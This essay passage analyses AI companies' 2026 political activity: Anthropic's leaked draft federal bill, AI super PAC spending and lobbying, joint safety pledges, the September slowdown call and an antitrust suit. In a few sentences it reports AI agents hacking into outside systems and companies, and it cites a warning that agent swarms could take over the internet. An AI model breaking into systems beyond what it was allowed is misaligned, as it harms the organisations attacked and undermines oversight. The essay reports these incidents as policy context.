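Cimino wrote that Anthropic had taken the draft's $1 billion and 50-person thresholds directly from California law. That is a fair defence of the numbers, but in California they help define which risks a developer has to plan for and which incidents it has to report. The draft also used them to limit when anyone could stop a model, and it required the danger to be imminent. None of the hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have caused damage on that scale. A court could have acted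 before the damage happened, but Commerce would have struggled to prove that an agent that had broken into one company was about to do $1 billion of damage. Cimino agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds.

**Preemption.** The FRONTIER Act may leave states free to ban dangerous models or require a kill switch. Anthropic's draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the company had always wanted preemption to be narrow, and that the draft favoured the states wherever it was ambiguous. He still promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the original wording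 "not precise enough".

Cimino also said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI safety law that leaves the states free to regulate. That is true, but the FRONTIER Act had already offered those members preemption in July, in exchange for a stronger regulator. Anthropic may have thought the FRONTIER Act could not pass, but Cimino did not say so in his reply on preemption, which would have been the natural place for it.

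### Whom the draft protected

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The company had reason to worry, because the government had designated it a "supply chain risk" to national security. On 26 March a federal court in California gave Anthropic a preliminary victory against the designation, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The June export order, which shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, followed what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls" with officials. Anthropic had fared better in court than with the executive branch that year, so it would naturally want judges to make the decisions.

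The draft reflects this experience quite closely. According to Politico, it barred every federal "department, agency, or officer" other than Commerce from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit on other officials, so that clause alone reveals little about Anthropic. Unlike the Act, the draft would also have required Commerce to get a judge's permission.

However, Cimino wrote that the draft would not have replaced the government's export controls. If he is right, officials could have repeated the June order. Both accounts could be accurate if an export order counts as restricting who may use a model rather than suspending it, but that distinction made little practical difference in June. The June order also can't be the only reason Anthropic preferred a court, because the framework predates it.

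The draft gives the rivalry explanation very little support. OpenAI, Google and xAI would have had the same protection from Commerce, the same lenient evaluators and the same relief from state laws as Anthropic. Anthropic would have gained more than a competitor on better terms with the administration, but only because it was in greater danger to begin with. The draft was an ideal opportunity for Anthropic to add a clause burdening a particular competitor, and none of the critics found one.

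The best counterargument is that the draft could have hurt smaller companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some social media users suspected Anthropic's strategy might put open-source competitors at a disadvantage, and a threshold of 10^25 operations does cover more developers than one of 10^26. But the draft was a poor barrier to entry, because the $500 million revenue test would presumably have spared the smallest developers the most expensive duties, and weak evaluators would have kept costs down for the rest.

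Self-protection is closest to the business-model explanation, though imperfectly, because the harm to the company comes more from its relations with one administration than from how it makes money. Belief may also have contributed. People can sincerely worry both about dangerous models and about officials abusing the power to ban them, and Amodei's June essay treats the balance between state and society as one of five main policy problems. But belief in the danger of AI would not lead anyone to leave out licensing for evaluators or the power to update the rules, and neither omission was needed to protect Anthropic from political abuse.

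Anthropic's private lobbying may have gone beyond the draft. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relays a claim by Punchbowl's sources that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic had considerable influence over a federal bill. The report leaves unclear whether the company wanted stricter rules or more protection.

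### Whether Anthropic is one chooser

On 7 December Amodei gave a different account of the draft in a reply on X to a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the company's approach, and that the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document. According to EconoTimes, he also said that the preemption language was too broad and that he had not read the text.

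The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) published a translation of the post, in which Amodei strongly disagrees with the critic's prediction about what Anthropic will do next. He writes that the company will support the measures it has said it will support, including mandatory testing, employee-level access for evaluators, and limits on the pace of development when a model isn't safe. He also writes that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard for the states rather than a maximum, and that this will soon become clear.

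Anthropic's account of the draft changed a good deal in seven weeks. In October a spokesperson presented it as sensible policy that Congress should act on. Cimino then defended most of it and promised to revise the rest. By December Amodei, the chief executive, was saying that it should never have looked like a finished bill. His version is convenient for him but not implausible, since even chief executives who have published essays on a subject don't read everything their lobbyists write about it.

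If Amodei didn't read the draft, it is weak evidence of what he wants, but still good evidence of what Anthropic's federal affairs team thought the company could accept. The team knew the framework and knew that Congress was interested in preemption. Where the framework offered a choice of ways to block a model, the team chose a mild one. The framework's vagueness looked like a useful negotiating tactic in June, but it left the important decisions to the drafters.

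The division of work inside Anthropic may also explain its most obvious inconsistency. In the summer the company's state lobbyists campaigned for the Massachusetts evaluations, and by the end of September its federal team had a draft that would have overridden them. This could have happened without any plan, though it looks like deliberate positioning, if the state team spent its days with state senators who wanted tougher laws and the federal team with members of Congress who wanted fewer such laws.

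Whatever the cause, the draft would have had the same effect on the law if the congressional offices that received it had copied it into a bill. Those offices had every reason to treat it as Anthropic's position, regardless of who at the company had read it. It is reasonable to treat a company as one actor when predicting how it will affect the law, and so to count the draft against Anthropic. Positions that a company's leaders have personally approved and its lobbyists also follow are a safer guide to what the leaders believe.

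The same allowance has to apply to other companies. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield may also have come from a policy team whose superiors had not studied the bill. Anyone who excuses Anthropic's draft on those grounds can't treat OpenAI's testimony as proof of what Sam Altman wants.

Amodei has said that he will lobby in person at the state and federal levels in the coming months, so this excuse will not be available for whatever text he supports next. If he backs a bill that lets the Commerce Department stop a model before going to court, Anthropic will be accepting a power that its own draft withheld. The government that would hold this power has already used its existing powers against the company.

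## Money spent on elections and lobbying

Circulating a draft bill took some of Anthropic's lawyers' time, and the company could back away from parts of it once critics objected. Political donors, however, can't get their money back. Super PACs also report dates and amounts to the Federal Election Commission, so outsiders can compare how much different people were willing to pay.

The size of a donation doesn't show the donor's motive. If a donor gives $25 million and expects it to raise the chance of a favourable law by one percentage point, the law would have to be worth $2.5 billion to them for the donation to break even. It could be worth that much to someone with a large stake in a leading AI company, so a donation of this size is consistent with self-interest as well as conviction. An executive's personal donation is also weaker evidence about a company than a payment from the company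 itself.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour light AI rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

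Nearly all the network's disclosed money comes from two sources, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles election filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. Trackers list no donation from OpenAI itself, though they sometimes credit such gifts to the donor's employer, which makes it look as if OpenAI paid.

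Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) records the February gift as a single $25 million contribution from Andreessen Horowitz's management company and attributes half to each founder.

Public First Action, a nonprofit on the other side, wants stronger AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless those safeguards are in place. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. It has three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Defending Our Values (for Republicans).

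| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money the groups say they have raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Receipts that a tracker found in filings | $80.8 million by early December | $12.9 million by 22 October |
| Spending on federal races | $37.6 million in 50 races by early December | $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October |
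| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The groups' own totals are much higher than those in their filings. The $140 million that Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported for Leading the Future covers affiliated groups and probably includes money for the nonprofit. Public First's disclosed receipts are lower than its spending. Citation Needed's *Public First* seems to leave out most of what the nonprofit gave to its own super PACs. The nonprofit gave one of them, Jobs and Democracy, nearly $10 million between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and the original donors of that money are not publicly known.

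Some of Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### What Anthropic's $40 million could pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads.

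In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred its gift from being used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed this only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the restriction covered both gifts and applied to state and local races as well as federal ones.

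Anthropic's money did not pay for Public First's campaign ads, although many accounts say it did. But the gifts probably helped the election campaign indirectly. Under the usual interpretation of the tax rules, a nonprofit like Public First Action must keep political activity below half of its spending. If it spends $40 million of Anthropic's money on educating the public, it can spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections. Education can also look a lot like campaigning. One of the group's ads said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

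Anthropic's silence between February and April is some evidence of positioning. Transformer argues that the mistaken reports helped Public First, because politicians and other donors thought a very rich company was backing its campaigns. Anthropic could have corrected the reports with one sentence. The restriction may have been a legal precaution, so it doesn't show that Anthropic disapproved of spending on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May.

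Even with the restriction, $40 million is much more than Anthropic spent on any state bill. The gifts are good evidence that it wanted AI regulation to become a bigger political issue, but weaker evidence of how strict it wanted the law to be, because two months after the second gift its federal team had drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws in exchange for fairly weak federal rules.

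### Meta's committees

Meta funds super PACs with company money, so its spending is better evidence of a corporate preference than Brockman's. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project to fight "onerous" state AI bills. Two other committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, support Republicans and Democrats respectively, and Meta has another for California.

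Axios gives $65 million for Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow alone. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) gives the same figure for Meta's committees in several states, including California. The $65 million probably includes the $45 million, because *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists $45 million for the first committee and $20 million for the Californian one. By June, the tracker had found only $1.9 million in spending, so most of the money was still unspent or had not appeared in the filings it covered.

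Meta fought SB 1047 and wanted Congress to ban state AI laws, so its focus on state legislatures makes sense. It is targeting state rules in general, and its choice of political committees doesn't single out OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, a direct competitor, joined Meta in funding California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for state legislative races, and shared business interests explain that partnership much better than rivalry does.

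### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025. The district is so safely Democratic that whoever won the primary would effectively win the seat. Leading the Future attacked him through Think Big. In one early ad, Think Big argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

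Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, and Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13.2 million supporting him. Other groups brought total spending in his favour to nearly $19 million. They included You Can Push Back, which the crypto investor Chris Larsen founded, and Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that supports stronger AI rules.

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) goes too far in attributing the combined spending on both sides to the two companies. More than $5 million came from outside both networks, OpenAI had given Leading the Future nothing, and Anthropic had barred Public First from using its gift this way. "Proxy war" fairly describes how the race looked to voters, but it is poor evidence of what either company decided to do.

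Bores came second on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39 per cent of the vote and had help from a $10 million contribution by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Since Lasher was already the favourite, it's hard to say whether the AI money changed the result. Bores thought the attacks had drawn attention to AI, and they seem to have made him better known.

Leading the Future defeated the candidate but not his policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

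Donors' spending can rarely be linked to a particular version of a bill, but Leading the Future's stated reason for opposing Bores makes that link. The network says it supports the RAISE Act as Governor Hochul signed it, after she had obtained smaller penalties and other changes. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains that the network opposed Bores in large part because he had pushed for the stricter version. That version had already failed by the time the network did most of its spending, so the network was presumably trying to discourage other legislators from writing something similar.

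Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, and Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, both interpreted the spending as a message to other politicians. White pointed out that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. Spending eight million dollars to keep one person out of the House makes more sense if it also makes dozens of state legislators nervous. Public First had a similar reason to spend even more, since it wanted to show that a sponsor of AI safety laws would have support.

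Defeating Bores would not have given OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic. The RAISE Act applies to both companies, and so would any stricter law he might have supported in Congress. If the campaign had frightened legislators away from safety laws, Anthropic would have avoided the same compliance costs as OpenAI.

### The November elections

Both networks had excellent records before the general election. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced theirs. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. But win rates can be misleading when a group mostly backs favourites.

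Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races this cycle. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake had backed the winner in only 10 of 18 competitive races. Most of the other races were safe for its candidates. Donating to a safe candidate may buy goodwill, but it has little effect on who wins.

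The AI networks were even more cautious in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal filings a week before the election and found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Leading the Future then spent heavily on the Senate race in South Carolina. Its spending in support of the Republican Darline Graham eventually reached $5.2 million, including money for her primary runoff.

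Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The table lists the competitive races that involved either network and had results by the next morning. Most of the entries come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Network and spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
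| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

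Public First did slightly better than Leading the Future in these races, but five results are too few to show that voters preferred its side. Both networks had backed Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that description omits its own loss in Alabama.

Voters were unhappy about AI, and rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But data centres affect electricity bills and local land, so someone who votes against one may have no opinion about outside audits. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, also collected more than 175 of the networks' ads and found that most did not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American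 Mission ad that promoted a candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned only technology investment to "defeat China".

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors. Altman may have been distancing OpenAI from an unpopular campaign, but his comment is another reason not to treat Brockman's donation as company policy.

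### Federal lobbying totals

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying, according to an analysis by the nonprofit Issue One that Michigan Public cites. That total excludes Anthropic. Most of it presumably came from Meta and Alphabet, since OpenAI was spending only a little over $500,000 a quarter at the start of the year.

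In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter. Meta spent $5.99 million that quarter, nearly twice as much as the two combined.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. This implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the company figures Stan reports add up to only $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts lobbying expenses differently, so its figure can't be added to the others to get a yearly total. By its count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the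 start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

These totals don't show whether a company lobbied for or against a bill. They also combine spending on safety rules with spending on everything else the company wanted from Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement in the second quarter. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration over its "supply chain risk" designation and the export order on its models, which could explain much of its increase. The figures also leave out state lobbying, including the talks in Illinois and Massachusetts.

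Anthropic, which asks for stricter rules than OpenAI does, spent about $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.2 million. This contradicts the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a critic of the industry, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". It would also be wrong to count all of Anthropic's spending as support for regulation, given what its leaked draft bill contained.

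The lobbying budgets are also small compared with the donations, so lobbying reports leave out most of the money. The Brockmans' $25 million was about eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in those six months.

### Each other's companies or each other's policies

White told NPR that the political antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andreessen Horowitz would presumably profit if OpenAI did better than Anthropic. If the networks were spending to damage a competitor's reputation before it went public, they would not need a law that burdened one company more than the other.

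Kovacevich claims that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's efforts to pass AI laws. The dates only partly support him. Before the group launched, Anthropic had mildly supported SB 1047 and opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not endorse SB 53 until September 2025, after the launch. The Senate had removed the ban from Trump's tax bill on 1 July, only weeks before the group launched. Andreessen Horowitz had made that ban a top priority, so its founders had an obvious reason to start spending on elections regardless of what Anthropic did.

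The networks' spending suggests that they were mainly fighting over policy. Their biggest dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws, but even there they are closer than their ads imply. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", and Leading the Future accepts the final RAISE Act. By late June they had fought over only one race, and in Florida both supported the same candidate for governor, Byron Donalds. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran ads citing his apparent opposition to preemption. Networks that mainly wanted to defeat each other would probably not have backed the same candidate, though both may also have wanted to be on good terms with the frontrunner.

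The business-model explanation best fits Leading the Future's largest donors. They founded a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI companies and benefits from light rules for all of them, and they gave about two-thirds of the disclosed money. The explanation fits Brockman less well, because OpenAI endorsed Illinois's yearly audits and later asked California for a stricter law. But he gave his money before either decision, and he may have disagreed with them or wanted one national rule, however strict.

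### Donations from OpenAI's employees

Some OpenAI employees have given money to the other side. Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC between April and June 2026. It did not break the total down by company. Guardrails Alliance also advertises support from current and former OpenAI employees, and from John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

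OpenAI's share of the Public First money must have been small. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter, and Citation Needed lists $3.15 million in gifts from six people at Anthropic, including Amodei, in the same months. If all of that went to the super PAC, everyone else gave it only about $250,000. OpenAI employees may have given more to the nonprofit. Carson says it has received donations from them, but it doesn't publish the amounts.

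Even small gifts can be informative about the donors. An OpenAI employee with shares in the company would benefit financially if it avoided costly rules, and has no commercial reason to help a group that Anthropic funds. The most plausible motive is a belief that the rules are needed, although former employees may also have grievances against the company. The donations show that people with inside knowledge of the same company disagree about regulation strongly enough to pay for opposing campaigns. They don't show what most of OpenAI's staff think, because the donors chose to give and may be quite unlike their colleagues. Brockman's donation is also personal, though he has far more influence over OpenAI's lobbying than these donors do.

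## Joint statements and the lobbying that ran beside them

While people at OpenAI and Anthropic paid for opposing political campaigns, the two companies kept signing the same safety promises. They had done so since July 2023, when seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. A law that requires what a company has already promised should require little change from it, so the company's position on the law is some evidence of how seriously it took the promise.

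### What the companies promised

In the broad 2023 commitments, the companies agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, but the companies said they intended them to last until regulations on much the same issues took effect, so they had at least accepted that such regulations might come.

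A few days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members cooperate on safety research and share information about good practice. They make few commitments that an outsider could check, and no state bill would have required this cooperation. The incident reports in SB 53 and SB 315 come closest, but they go to the government, not to competitors.

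The most specific promises came from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including xAI and the five named above, signed a commitment to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company's framework would state the level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

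On 29 August 2024, the day of the California Senate's final vote on SB 1047, OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their new models before release. Altman wrote on X that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", which GZERO Media (2024) took as a rebuke to California. Brian Albrecht, an economist, told the outlet that the agreement was "a very standard response to expected regulation". Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, complained that nobody outside knew how much access the government was getting, or whether it could ask a company to delay a release.

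### Whether the bills asked for more

Senator Wiener often said that SB 1047 required large developers to do what they had already committed to do, above all to test their models for catastrophic risks. He was right about testing. His bill was milder than the Seoul promises in one respect, because it restricted the release and use of a dangerous model, while the companies had promised not to develop one. But the companies had not promised in Washington or Seoul to hire a compliance auditor every year, check the identity of cloud customers or pay fines, so a company could oppose SB 1047 without breaking its promises.

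SB 53 is a better test, because its main duty is close to the Seoul promise: publish a safety framework and follow it. It even makes the promise to stop enforceable in a roundabout way. If a developer's framework says that it will halt a model above a certain level of risk, California can fine it for going ahead. (The developer could always soften the framework first.)

| Company | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | SB 53, before it passed |
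| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Mildly in favour once amended | Endorsed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Opposed unless amended | None registered |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Objected in a letter to Wiener | None registered |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | None on the June 2024 list | None registered |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Opposed | None registered |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Musk endorsed it | None registered |

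All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but only Anthropic endorsed the bill that would enforce them. Cost is a poor explanation for the other five's silence, because a company keeping its promise already had a safety framework, and the fines were small.

### Hypocrisy or flexibility

The cynical explanation is that companies make promises to earn goodwill and make a law look unnecessary, and that a company that then resists the law never meant its promise to be binding. Albrecht's remark and events at OpenAI in 2026 both point to this explanation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A binding duty might not have changed their decision, but it would have made ignoring the warnings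 riskier for them.

A company can also reasonably keep a promise while opposing a law that would require the same thing. Methods of testing AI models change every few months, and a company can adapt how it keeps a promise while still honoring its spirit, with some embarrassment as the penalty for breaking it. Under a statute, even a harmless departure from the wording can lead to investigations and lawsuits. Anthropic, the developer friendliest to regulation, made a version of this argument in 2024 when it objected to state officials enforcing safety rules before any harm had happened.

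In August 2024, the same month it came out against SB 1047, OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required watermarks on AI-generated content. The bill would have made one of the 2023 promises a legal duty.

But SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, so a company that mainly wants flexibility should be fairly happy with it. OpenAI instead asked California to treat it as compliant because of commitments it had made elsewhere, and backed the law only after Newsom had signed it. A preference for flexibility therefore explains the opposition to SB 1047 much better than the silence on SB 53. The companies may have feared that SB 53 would lead to stricter laws, and events in Illinois and Massachusetts have since justified that fear.

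### The slowdown call of September 2026

The next round of joint statements concerned the speed of AI development. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country build AI above a specified level of capability.

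On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. He proposed three steps and restated them in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

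Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all replied the same day that they agreed. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the sequence took nine hours and that the four laboratories "rarely agree on anything".

Pacing was easy to agree on. Endorsing it on 12 September did not commit an executive to a limit on training, a release date or an inspector. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that two months later "no one knows" what pacing means or how to carry it out, and that saying you favour it is much easier than defending any particular mechanism.

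In the same weeks, the companies lobbied on much more specific proposals and disagreed about them. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's negotiations, which Anthropic distrusted. OpenAI and Google had opposed the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic was campaigning for. OpenAI had endorsed its four California bills three days before the slowdown call. Musk's company has taken no known position on any of these. Gold and Wu concluded that the companies lacked consensus despite the weekend's apparent unity, and noted that House Speaker Mike Johnson was talking about a "partnership" with them.

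None of the bills the companies were publicly backing would have set a pace for AI development. The strongest could have stopped a particular dangerous model, but only as an emergency measure. This looks bad for all four executives, though Amodei's proposals were new and legislative language takes months to write, which Anthropic later gave as its reason for leaving them out of its draft federal bill. The gap between the executives' statements and the bills is therefore weak evidence of insincerity in September, but it will be stronger evidence if it remains next spring.

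OpenAI's requests looked the most contradictory. It wanted matching state laws, mandatory federal rules and a stricter law in California, while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a super PAC that wants federal law to override state laws. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that these positions are consistent if one asks "who holds the pen". That fits OpenAI's position in Massachusetts, but the argument relies on Brockman's personal donation and doesn't clearly distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic, which was drafting an entire bill itself.

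### The White House accord

Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation. On 29 September he gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

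Wiener's test applies here too. In August OpenAI and Google opposed a Massachusetts rule requiring outside evaluators, and in September they signed a pledge to have them. A company could want evaluators but dislike the Massachusetts schedule, though the pledge, unlike the rule, was unenforceable.

Anthropic was not much more consistent that day. Basu reports that its staff last edited the leaked draft bill, which would rely on unlicensed evaluators and override state laws, on the day Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to think the work was done and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

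According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the White House has been considering whether to give it legal force. If it does, each signer will have to decide whether it wants the accord enforced. Meta's decision would be especially informative because Meta signed the accord but was not among the four companies that backed the slowdown, and it has fought nearly every binding rule so far.

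### The antitrust suit

Some of the companies' customers think the executives meant what they said on 12 September and are suing the companies over it. The suit, filed on 18 September in federal court in northern California, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly give subscribers less for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

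The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object if a company slows down on its own, asks Congress for regulation or requests an antitrust exemption. They trace the coordination to the July letter, in which employees described an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares the fear behind the call for a slowdown. He said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

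Under American antitrust law, collusion generally requires an agreement between competitors, not just similar behavior. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that four public statements amounted to an agreement. Amodei made a proposal and three people said they liked it, which may be weak evidence of an agreement. Courts also give wide protection to companies that lobby together. But competitors can use public announcements to coordinate, and a court could let the plaintiffs look for private messages.

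Amodei had anticipated the problem in the September essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between laboratories, and that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said at a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

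Altman had a point, since the Frontier Model Forum has let competitors discuss safety for three years without a waiver. But Amodei was proposing that companies agree on how fast to build the next model, which is much riskier legally than sharing research on testing. Anthropic wanted the government's permission first, while OpenAI wanted to start on its own terms, which fits what each company has asked for elsewhere. Neither position would have given one company an advantage over the other, because a waiver would cover every company taking part.

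### Telling collusion from rivalry

The lawsuit treats the joint statements as evidence that the companies have stopped competing. The rivalry explanation treats the same statements as a cover for competition. A simple example shows why the statements alone can't settle it. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or slow down, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
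| A slows down | 12, 12 | 5, 15 |
| A races | 15, 5 | 10, 10 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race, because each would get 12 instead of 10. Neither will slow down alone, because it would then get 5 instead of 10. The employees described this pressure in July.

The numbers don't show why slowing down together is worth 2 more than racing. It may be because both companies save on computing power and can go on selling older models, as the subscribers suspect, or because both face a smaller chance of a catastrophe, as the executives say. A company that wants the 15 would also call for everyone to slow down, then keep going while its competitor stopped.

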